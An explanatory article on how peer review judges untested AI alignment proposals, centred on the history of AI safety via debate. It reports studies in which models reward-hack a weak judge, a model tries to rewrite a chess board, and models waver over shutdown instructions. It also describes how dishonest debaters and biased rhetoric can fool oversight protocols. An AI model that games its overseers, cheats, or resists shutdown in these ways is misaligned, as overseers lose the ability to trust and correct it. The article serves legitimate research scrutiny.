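# How well peer review judges AI alignment proposals that have not been tested

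## What an untested alignment proposal is and how review works

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values", and notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Much of this work is experimental. Researchers train or modify a language model, measure how often it deceives users or cheats on a task, and publish the results. Reviewers can then assess whether the measurements are sound.

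An untested alignment proposal is a method, design or research programme for making AI systems behave as intended, published without experiments that test its main claim. Journals and conferences mostly judge such proposals as they judge other work, through conventional peer review, in which a few unpaid experts assess the manuscript in confidence and an editor or committee accepts or rejects it. Alignment researchers disagree about whether this process can tell good untested proposals from bad ones.

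### Why the experiments are missing

The system a proposal concerns often does not exist yet, since much alignment theory is about AI far more capable than people. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can test in advance a method for restraining an AI powerful enough to take over the world, because a failure would leave no second attempt. This argument applies more to the final step, when the method is first used on such an AI, than to the steps before it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that some once purely theoretical ideas became easier to test as AI improved. One of his examples is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later.

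In other cases the main claim is a theorem, and running a language model cannot confirm it. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, tells its reviewers that a theory paper "shouldn't be penalized for lacking experiments".

Some authors lack the resources to test their proposals. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the processors that run AI models) at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Carlsmith observes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than experiments on making models more capable, so a lack of resources is not always a good excuse. The excuse is strongest for proposals that would change how developers train a large model from the beginning, because even a single trial is expensive.

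### Five kinds of proposal

Untested proposals come in roughly five kinds, and one paper may contain several.

- A theorem is a proved statement about an idealised system. Qiu, for example, showed in 2025 that no mechanism for aggregating preferences can satisfy certain natural fairness and independence conditions together under realistic learning constraints, according to *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026).
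- A formal framework is a set of definitions in which to state and study a problem. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel originated, extends the standard theory of decision under uncertainty to agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong; the description comes from the Alignment Journal, a new journal run by alignment researchers.
- A protocol with an analysed guarantee is a procedure together with a proof of what it achieves under stated assumptions. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give rules for a debate between two AI systems that help a human judge reach the right answer.
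- A conceptual design describes a system and gives reasons to expect it to be safe, without a full proof or a working version. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a question-answering system with no persistent goals.
- A research agenda sets out problems for others to solve. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists questions by discipline, running roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical.

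A theorem is not established if its proof has a gap. A computer proof checker can rule out such gaps, but it cannot determine whether the theorem's assumptions hold for any real AI system.

A protocol gives reviewers more to check. In the debate that Li and colleagues describe, one AI, Alice, defends a claim by breaking it into sub-claims, and another, Bob, searches for a false one. Suppose the claim holds if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong, and Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding a wrong one by picking a paper at random. If Alice had said 50 of 99, a single wrong paper would overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's breakdown is too sensitive to individual errors.

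Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number $\rho$, which is 4 when Alice says that two thirds of the papers support her. They prove that in a debate $d$ levels deep, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least $1/\rho^d$, so repeating the debate enough times makes a miss very unlikely. They also prove that any protocol that can only query human judgement as a black box needs at least on the order of $\rho^d$ queries.

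A critic can challenge Li and colleagues' guarantee without running an experiment, either by finding an error in the proof or by arguing that the questions people most need answered do not break into sub-claims this sturdy. Experiments can also be relevant. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with AI judges, on ten scientific and technological discoveries. The results for AI judges varied by model. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. These results are evidence about whether judges benefit from hearing a debate, but they do not test the assumption about sturdy sub-claims on which the guarantee rests.

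Disputes about a framework concern whether its definitions fit the problem, since a framework is neither true nor false. Early theory of debate assumed an AI that could solve PSPACE-complete problems, which no known method can solve efficiently in every case. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that no AI, however superhuman, is likely to solve the worst cases even of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. It concludes that theories of how people can supervise more capable AI should centre on learning. This objection is to an assumption rather than to any proof, and it requires no experiment.

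The most telling evidence about a conceptual design would be a working version. Until somebody builds one, critics can only look for ways the supposedly safe system might go wrong. The Scientist AI paper discusses one of these, the possibility that the system acquires goals after all, through deliberate modification or as an unintended effect. A research agenda is even harder to judge, because it makes no single claim that a critic could refute, and the evidence for it builds up over years as the work it prompts produces results.

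Carlsmith's main distinction is between research that people can check by experiment or formal methods and "conceptual" research, which they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He considers the human record on conceptual research weak, citing the persistent disagreements in philosophy and politics. Under his distinction, theorems count as checkable, but most designs and agendas do not. An untested proposal may still be falsifiable, meaning that an observation or counterexample could show it to be wrong.

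### What happens to a manuscript

An editor is the first to read a paper submitted to a journal. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR) publishes unusually full figures on its review process in *Transparent publishing* (2026). An editor-in-chief or associate editor may reject a paper before any reviewer reads it (a desk rejection), for instance because it is outside the journal's scope or lacks importance for AI researchers at large. An associate editor and reviewers handle the remaining papers, and JAIR names originality and significance as its measures of quality. JAIR rejects papers that need major revision but encourages authors to resubmit them, and the same people handle the new version where possible.

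For 2025, JAIR reports a 10.6% chance of acceptance overall and 56.3% for papers that escape desk rejection. These figures imply that editors desk-reject about four in five submissions, so a rejection from such a journal usually comes without a reviewer's opinion on whether the work is correct. Readers see the accepted articles and, at JAIR, these statistics.

Machine learning conferences review papers on a fixed schedule, with more layers of oversight. Under the NeurIPS handbook (2026), authors submit an anonymous paper of at most nine pages and choose a contribution type, such as "Theory" or "Concept & Feasibility". Reviewers bid for papers, then score each paper they are assigned from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, from 1 to 6 overall, and from 1 to 5 on their own confidence. An area chair, who oversees a paper's reviewers, then tells the authors which points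 could change the outcome. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss, and the area chair settles the decision with a senior area chair, who goes over it with the program chairs at the top. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers without the reviewers' names and keeps rejected papers private unless their authors choose otherwise.

NeurIPS does not expect reviewers of theory papers to verify every line of a proof, and only reviewers who give the highest confidence score state that they checked the mathematics carefully, so a theorem can pass review without anyone having checked its full proof. The overall scale is the same for every contribution type, and its sample reason for rejecting a technically solid paper is "limited evaluation". The "Concept & Feasibility" type is for ideas too large to validate in one paper, but NeurIPS still wants strong support for them, and the handbook's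 short description of the type mentions "preliminary results". An author with a conceptual design and no results might well be unsure which type to choose.

Preprint servers publish papers without peer review, but they do screen them. At arXiv, the main server for AI research, volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in the subject check a paper's content and category before it appears. They don't score papers or give feedback. They can move a paper to another category or decline it for lack of originality, significance or scholarly form. They may also decline research proposals, which could include some alignment agendas. Position papers, which argue for a view and report no new results, have a separate rule. Once a paper appears, it stays in the permanent record, but the public never learns what the moderators declined.

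On a research forum, work is usually judged after it is done. The Alignment Forum explained its process in a 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* At that time, some 50 to 100 members could post without review. Anyone else could submit a post and wait a few days for a decision, or publish it on LessWrong, the more open sister site, and hope that a member or administrator would promote it to the Forum. Readers then vote and comment, and the whole exchange is public. The FAQ calls this a "distributed rating of quality" and equates it with peer review, but voters are not given a specific question to answer and nobody issues a final verdict.

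A grant panel judges work that nobody has done yet. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes the 2025 round of an international fund for alignment research. Applicants first sent an outline containing a problem statement of at most 500 words and a list of earlier research. Assessors judged whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to develop a full application with an assigned expert. A panel independent of those experts assessed the full application, and each funder in the coalition could also score it by its own criteria. The applicants' record counted explicitly, unlike at NeurIPS, where reviewers don't see authors' names. The round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The guidance provides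 for telling applicants the outcome but not for publishing scores.

### Three questions in one verdict

A decision to accept or reject a paper can mix three separate questions. The first is whether the work is correct. The second is whether it is relevant to alignment, meaning that it would help make AI systems behave as intended if it were correct. The third is whether it is worth pursuing, meaning that it deserves further work now, whether or not there is good reason to believe it.

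The history of debate, as Li and colleagues tell it, shows that the three questions can have different answers. In 2018 Irving and colleagues published a protocol that works if the debaters have unlimited computing power. In 2020 Barnes described a problem for debaters with limited computing power, which includes all real systems: one side can use little computation to build a dishonest argument that the other cannot efficiently refute. The original mathematics remained correct, but its relevance to real systems was now in doubt. Theorists kept working on the protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found versions in 2024 and 2025 that avoid the problem for limited classes of questions, and Li and colleagues strengthened the guarantee in 2026. A reviewer in 2020 who judged the protocol mathematically correct, probably not relevant to real systems, and still worth developing would have had to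 combine those judgments into one recommendation.

Venues weight the three differently. The NeurIPS quality score is mainly about correctness, and the significance score is partly about whether others will build on the work. None of the NeurIPS scores is specific to alignment. UK AISI put relevance to alignment first and had no criterion for whether the underlying idea is true. An upvote on a forum can mean any of the three, or only that the reader enjoyed the post.

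Two further terms describe how good such judgements are. Reviewer agreement is how closely independent reviewers agree on the same work, beyond what chance would produce. The correction for chance is large because two reviewers who each accept a quarter of papers at random will still agree on five papers in eight, on average. Predictive validity is how well reviewers' judgements forecast the later value of the work. Agreement does not guarantee predictive validity, since two reviewers who both reject every paper without experiments will agree on all of those papers, including any that later prove important.

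## Where well-known untested proposals were published

Most well-known untested alignment proposals reached readers before any reviewer had accepted them. Six of the nine in the table below first came out as preprints. Another, *Corrigibility* (2015), on how to build an AI that does not resist correction or shutdown, appeared at a workshop, where review is usually lighter than at a main conference.

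Large conferences accepted the remaining two proposals, both from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game in which a robot must learn what a person wants while helping to achieve it. The off-switch game uses the same idea to show that a robot unsure of a person's goals can have a reason to let the person switch it off. Both papers extended mathematics that machine learning reviewers already used, which probably made them easier to judge than a new research programme.

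The preprints are more varied. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of a model answer those, and the model then trains on the combined answer. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) argues that training can produce a model whose goals differ from its developers' goals. Guaranteed safe AI calls for a proof that an AI's behaviour meets a safety specification, given an explicit model of the world. Functional decision theory is a theory of rational choice. It comes from agent foundations, which is mathematical research on ideal reasoning and decision-making, meant as groundwork for alignment.

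| Proposal | Where it appeared | Conventional peer review | Support it offered | Later tests and objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (2015) | AAAI workshop | Workshop review | Small formal models, with their flaws pointed out | Theorists took up the shutdown problem it posed |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (2016) | NeurIPS | Yes | Theorems and a small simulation | Obedience can fail if the robot's model of human goals is wrong |
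| Off-switch game (2017) | IJCAI | Yes | Analysis of a game between one person and one robot | The robot's reason to accept shutdown can vanish if its model is wrong |
| Functional decision theory (2017) | Preprint | A philosophy journal rejected it | Thought experiments | Philosophers' objections |
| Debate (2018) | Preprint | None before release | A theorem and a toy image experiment | Obfuscated arguments; mixed experimental results |
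| Iterated amplification (2018) | Preprint | None before release | Experiments on small algorithmic tasks | Obfuscated arguments may limit it too |
| Risks from Learned Optimization (2019) | Preprint and forum posts | None before release | Conceptual argument | Game-playing agents showed a related failure |
| Guaranteed safe AI (2024) | Preprint | None before release | Argument and a survey of possible components | A full test needs a working system |
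| Scientist AI (2025) | Preprint | None before release | Argument and an outline design | A full test needs a working system |

Peer review did not establish that a theorem's assumptions were realistic. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gave examples in which a programmer's error in the robot's model of human goals removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a conceptual paper, was not peer reviewed but still pointed to something testable. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end. This failure is related to the worst case in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, in which a model hides its goals, but is milder.

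Many of these proposals may be preprints because they are hard to publish in traditional venues. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, a forum post, gives *Risks from Learned Optimization* and logical induction (a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements) as examples. A commenter adds debate and complains of pressure to write more conventional papers. These are researchers' impressions, and they do not distinguish papers that reviewers rejected from papers that nobody submitted.

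A more serious limitation is that the table includes only proposals that became famous. It omits any good idea whose author gave up after reviewers wrongly rejected it, as well as the many bad preprints that readers rightly ignored. The table can show that a proposal did not need a journal to become influential, but it cannot show how often peer review is wrong. Following a single proposal from start to finish is more informative, and debate has the longest record.

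### Debate as proposed in 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to supervise an AI whose answers are too complicated for a person to check. Two AIs play a zero-sum game in which each answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The paper's central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, training AIs to win should also train them to be honest.

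Their argument from complexity theory replaces the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, $H$ can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI supplies an answer $x$ for $H$ to check, $H$ can judge questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, which make up the class NP. An opponent's reply $y$ extends this to $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$. Each further exchange adds another pair of quantifiers, and if the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the question's length, the result is PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

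Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a dispute. Suppose Alice misstates how many primes there are below a million. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range, and if her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is too. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and test whether that one number is prime.

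The theorem in "AI safety via debate" follows in two lines from a textbook description of PSPACE, so a referee would have had little to correct. Its relevance to real debates was much less certain, because it assumes a judge who never errs and debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as only analogies.

"AI Safety via Debate" also includes a toy experiment. The judge was an image classifier that saw a few pixels of a handwritten digit, while two debaters saw the whole image, argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels. One debater had to be honest and the other had to lie. With six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of digits. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images, even though an image counted as a loss if any of the nine false labels succeeded. With four pixels, the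 figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar did not have to commit to a false label in advance, the honest debater's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport them, so the experiment did not test the false statements a debater could make in words. Irving and colleagues tested those only in an informal game in which people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They found lying "extremely difficult" but reported no figures.

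The preprint acknowledged that judges might simply believe whatever fits their existing views. It also acknowledged that its method for checking a long simulation worked only if no step involved chance, since a dishonest debater could otherwise choose an unlikely but plausible outcome at every step.

### Obfuscated arguments and the attempts to repair debate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics problems, with human judges. The debaters soon found ways to cheat. For example, a dishonest debater could make a vague statement early and later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. Barnes and Christiano countered this with cross-examination, which lets the opponent later question a copy of the debater saved at the moment of each statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate went on to examine.

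They had no answer to another tactic. A dishonest debater asserts a sub-claim that would be true if the false answer were correct and that has about an even chance of being true anyway, then builds on it and repeats the process. If ten such sub-claims are independent, they will all be true only about once in a thousand times, so the argument almost certainly contains an error, but neither debater knows where. The honest debater can say only that some step is probably wrong, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

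Irving and others had raised the general worry years earlier. The new finding was that people could build such arguments in ordinary language, apparently for every physics question in the study. This sharply limited what debate could achieve in theory. Cross-examination had extended the reach of debate beyond PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, but only for debaters with unlimited computation. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to efficient computation, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, roughly those with a short proof that the judge can check efficiently with the help of random choices. They published these results as a forum post.

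*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) repaired part of the theory. In its protocols, an honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many, and the protocols also work when the system under debate involves chance. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

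*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to breaking arguments into parts, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice then picks an estimate that she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If Alice has hidden an error so well that even she cannot find it, she cannot tell which of Bob's estimates are wrong, and her expected reward is close to zero.

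This protection limits which true claims an honest Alice can defend. Her argument must be stable, much as in Li and colleagues' rules, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims must not overturn the conclusion. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it. This makes the protocol less useful but does not reward lying.

The main theorem in the first preprint was wrong. It defined stability using the conditional probability of one sub-claim given others, while the corrected version uses the probability of each sub-claim separately. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, the paper's last three authors, found and fixed the error, according to a footnote in the July 2026 version.

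*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) had been presented on the Alignment Forum, where it drew 17 comments in about three months. No commenter identified the error, which the mathematicians found by working through the proof, but several questioned the theorem's practical value. Barnes, who had run the original debates, praised the technical work but called the paper's title a bit misleading, because the protocol did not solve the examples in her 2020 post. She expected the authors to change the title, but the July 2026 version still has it. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if human judges had a systematic bias, and Irving agreed that this could break the scheme.

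In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. If a circuit of $s$ logic gates can do the computation, the judge has to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or about 23 for a million gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob names one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that gate. But this model again gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty gate, which he could not do in an obfuscated argument.

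Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, object to a different assumption, that one of the two debaters is truthful. Their judge questions a single AI and restores it to a saved state before each question, so that it cannot fit its answer to earlier ones. The method works for computations whose result does not change when a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human judgements behind it are wrong, and it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ judgements. In a test with a digit classifier in place of the human, a median of about 76 queries replaced as many as 67 million. The protocol fails if the AI can keep notes outside the saved state. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the separate concern that honest debaters who follow the rules can still disclose information they should not.

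### Experiments with human and AI judges

In the first experiments on reading comprehension, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) got better results by hiding the text from the judges. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) found gains with AI debaters, again with the text hidden. A 2024 study led by Kenton found that when no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

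Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time and nobody objects. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), stronger advisers made the judges in Khan's experiments less accurate. Comparing judges' accuracy before and after they hear arguments is therefore more informative. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) made this comparison for people judging claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

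*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a larger gain from a lower start. The experimenters arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though a coin flip between the two options would score 50%. On related points that the debate had not covered, judges' accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The extended paper describes this as the benefit transferring, but its own test gives $p = 1.0$, which is no evidence of an effect. In the 2025 forum discussion, Barnes had asked for a much tougher standard, that judges reach the right answer with very high reliability rather than just beat a baseline by a significant margin.

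Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) directly tested the worry about biased judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to be wordier, use more jargon, make a first impression sooner, or include fallacies. Across 369 judges, these tricks moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. No trick had a significant effect alone. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect. But an AI trained to win debates would also select for rhetoric that sways judges, with far more attempts.

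In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger debaters with weaker AI judges on programming and logic puzzles and let the participants argue for what they believed. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections, while the other judges only summarised them. Elasky and colleagues present this pattern as a hypothesis about when debate works, and it rests on only five pairings.

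These studies all measure judges, whereas the 2018 proposal was about training. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. In the baseline, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic, rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost, largely prevented this. Peak accuracy with the critic was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

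The game worked only after the researchers limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, critics wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. No one could have predicted this from the PSPACE theorem, because its judge has no weaknesses to exploit.

None of this settles the problem of obfuscated arguments raised in 2020. Irving wrote on the forum in 2025 that experiments since the original paper had been too underpowered to detect such arguments. Guan and Hou have since built what they describe in *When Debate Fails* as the first end-to-end version of prover-estimator debate with trained language models, and they present it as a study of misaligned incentives. Even with a reliable judge, the safety case in Buhl (2025), *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, also requires that success at debate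 makes a system mostly honest, that the system stays honest once in use, and that its users can tolerate some errors.

The 2018 proposal and the 2020 finding both circulated without conventional peer review. ICML, a large machine learning conference, published *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* in 2024, and NeurIPS accepted the study of judges' prior beliefs in 2026. The publicly documented flaws were found by the proposal's own authors, experimenters who watched debates go wrong, theorists who joined the project, and commenters on a forum, rather than by referees. Referees may have caught other mistakes that never reached readers.

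### A referee's report in public

Some machine learning conferences now publish reviews on a website called OpenReview. Rejected NeurIPS papers stay private by default, so the reports explaining why reviewers turned down a conceptual paper are the hardest to find. Philosophy journals normally publish no reports, but Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the functional decision theory paper for one such journal and posted an edited version of his report on his blog.

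*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) challenges causal decision theory, under which an agent judges an act by its consequences. Under functional decision theory, the agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output wherever that procedure operates, including in the mind of anyone predicting the agent. Suppose a blackmailer who is good at predicting people demands one dollar to keep a ruinous secret. An agent following causal decision theory would pay, but one following functional decision theory would refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed.

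In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says this advice is insane once the demand has arrived. He says his disagreement was no reason to reject the paper, since published papers rarely convince him. He asked instead whether it made a significant point, was clear, was correctly placed in the literature and supported its claims with coherent arguments, and he judged that it met only the first standard.

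Schwarz's most serious objection was to the theory's central calculation. To evaluate an option, the agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give. In ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so on that supposition a box would both contain a million dollars and be empty. The theory needs another way to reason about impossible suppositions, and Yudkowsky and Soares did not have one. They had flagged this as an open question, but Schwarz worried that they said so little about it.

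Schwarz also doubted Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives causal decision theory from simpler conditions on rational preference, carries over easily to their theory. He wrote that the new theory appears to violate the theorem's opening conditions. He questioned the claim that agents who follow the theory do better, because that depends on which decision problems count as fair. He also named two earlier proposals, by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, that closely resemble the theory and that the paper never mentions.

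Schwarz recommended that the journal accept a resubmission after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper, which had already been through one round. He thought it could probably have been published after a few more rounds, noting that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. He denied that it was rejected because its authors worked outside academia. In a 2022 post, Schwarz still cited the paper as a preprint. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a related paper on the same theory by Levinstein and Soares, was published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

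The case shows how much a specialist can find in an untested theory by reading alone. But it is one report, from a referee who took unusual care and chose to publish it, so it is weak evidence of what a typical author receives. Publication also let readers reply. One argued that the situations in which functional decision theory loses are impossible if the predictor never errs, and Schwarz replied that he had meant a predictor who sometimes does. His post now includes a clarification to that effect about the blackmailer. Such exchanges were rare. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a later forum post, observes that academic decision theorists had said little about the theory in public and cites only one exception.

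## The case for demanding experiments or proofs

Schwarz found serious flaws in functional decision theory just by reading the paper, but few submissions get a reader who can do that. Machine learning and computer science venues mostly rely on a simpler standard, which is that authors should show with an experiment or a proof that their method does what they say.

Reviewers demand experiments or proofs largely because experience has shown that training methods often fail in ways their designers did not foresee. Google DeepMind's debate critics, for example, were unexpectedly long-winded.

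Results also give reviewers something to check. They can look for a missing control condition in an experiment or a gap in a proof, and other reviewers can repeat the check. When a proposal rests on a hunch, a reviewer who doubts it can only respond with their own. This advantage is limited, since reviewers at NeurIPS often disagree about papers with results too.

A common standard also makes it harder for researchers in a young field to overrate one another's work. When authors and reviewers know one another and share a worry about AI, an argument that confirms the worry can seem stronger than it is. An experiment gives outsiders who don't share the worry a way to judge the work.

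### Complaints about rigour

Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticised machine learning as a whole in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, they objected to four habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what caused an improvement in results, using mathematics to impress rather than clarify, and using terms misleadingly. For example, an author might report that a technique works and then state why without testing that explanation.

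Untested alignment proposals can show three of these habits. Readers of a conceptual design may struggle to tell what its author knows from what the author only finds plausible. However, papers with plenty of experiments can still fail to identify what caused an improvement, so having results does not make a paper rigorous. Lipton and Steinhardt agreed that the field would correct such problems, but only through recurring debate about what counts as a reasonable standard.

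Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute made a similar complaint in *Lessons from a Chimp* about alignment research on scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals that people do not want it to have. They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Research on teaching apes sign language began with apparent successes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers recorded such feats without working out how often they would happen by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, then documented every interaction between Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's famous "sentence" of 16 signs was a string of repeated requests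 for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in research on scheming. Many claims rested on anecdotes, studies often lacked hypotheses and control conditions, the theory behind them was weak or unclear, and researchers often exaggerated their findings. One study, for instance, reported that AI models cheat at chess. Summerfield and colleagues accepted this for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study's definition of cheating also covered unexpected moves, which might just be bad moves.

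In other studies, researchers gave a model conflicting instructions, such as to complete its task at all costs and to shut itself down, and reported any wavering as resistance to shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggested testing the same conflict with a harmless subject, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavered just as much over desserts, the original result would be weak evidence of a desire to survive.

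They also observed that a small, overlapping set of authors from a "tight-knit community" had written most of the papers. As far as they could see, none of the primary studies they cited as evidence of scheming had been formally peer reviewed. They wanted better methods because they took the risk of scheming seriously. Their criticism applies to work published by mid-2025.

These studies were experiments, so the comparison supports the ordinary standard only indirectly. If researchers who share a worry can misread data, they can presumably misjudge an argument without data at least as easily. But Summerfield and colleagues also complained that the field had no clear theory of what would count as evidence of scheming, and developing one is conceptual work.

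In *Preregister Experiments with AI Agents*, which ICML accepted for 2026, Michelle Vaccaro has since argued that researchers should commit to their plans before running such experiments. Trying another prompt or model is so easy that a researcher can continue until a striking result appears, and readers would find this hard to detect.

### AAAI's track for alignment papers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the largest AI conferences, already had a special track for alignment in 2025. In its call for the 2026 track, AAAI (2025) said it wanted to put alignment on the same level as research on making AI more capable. Topics ranged from modelling human preferences to controlling superintelligent systems. One of the three chairs, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, was lead author on the papers about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the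 off-switch game, so the organisers were hardly hostile to theory.

The call set out four criteria for reviewers:

- Relevance to AI alignment: whether the paper addresses a problem central to developing safe and secure AI that is aligned with human values.
- Engagement with existing literature: whether it places itself within the field and discusses earlier approaches to the problem.
- Methodological or analysis novelty: whether it offers a new method, perspective or analysis.
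- Quality of evaluation: whether the evaluation is sufficient to "prove its utility" for achieving or understanding alignment.

AAAI did not say that an evaluation must be an experiment. A theorist could reasonably argue that a proof is an evaluation, and that a theorem showing that a whole class of methods must fail helps people understand alignment. A conceptual design is harder to defend. Its author can compare it with rival designs, work through ways it might fail, or analyse a small formal model, as the 2015 paper on corrigibility did, but a reviewer could still reply that none of this proves the design useful. A research agenda may contain no method to evaluate.

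Page limits were also a difficulty for theorists. AAAI allowed seven pages of technical content in 2026 and keeps that limit for the 2027 conference, where reviewers do not have to read supplementary material (AAAI, 2026). Long proofs usually go in the supplement, so they may go unchecked, as at NeurIPS.

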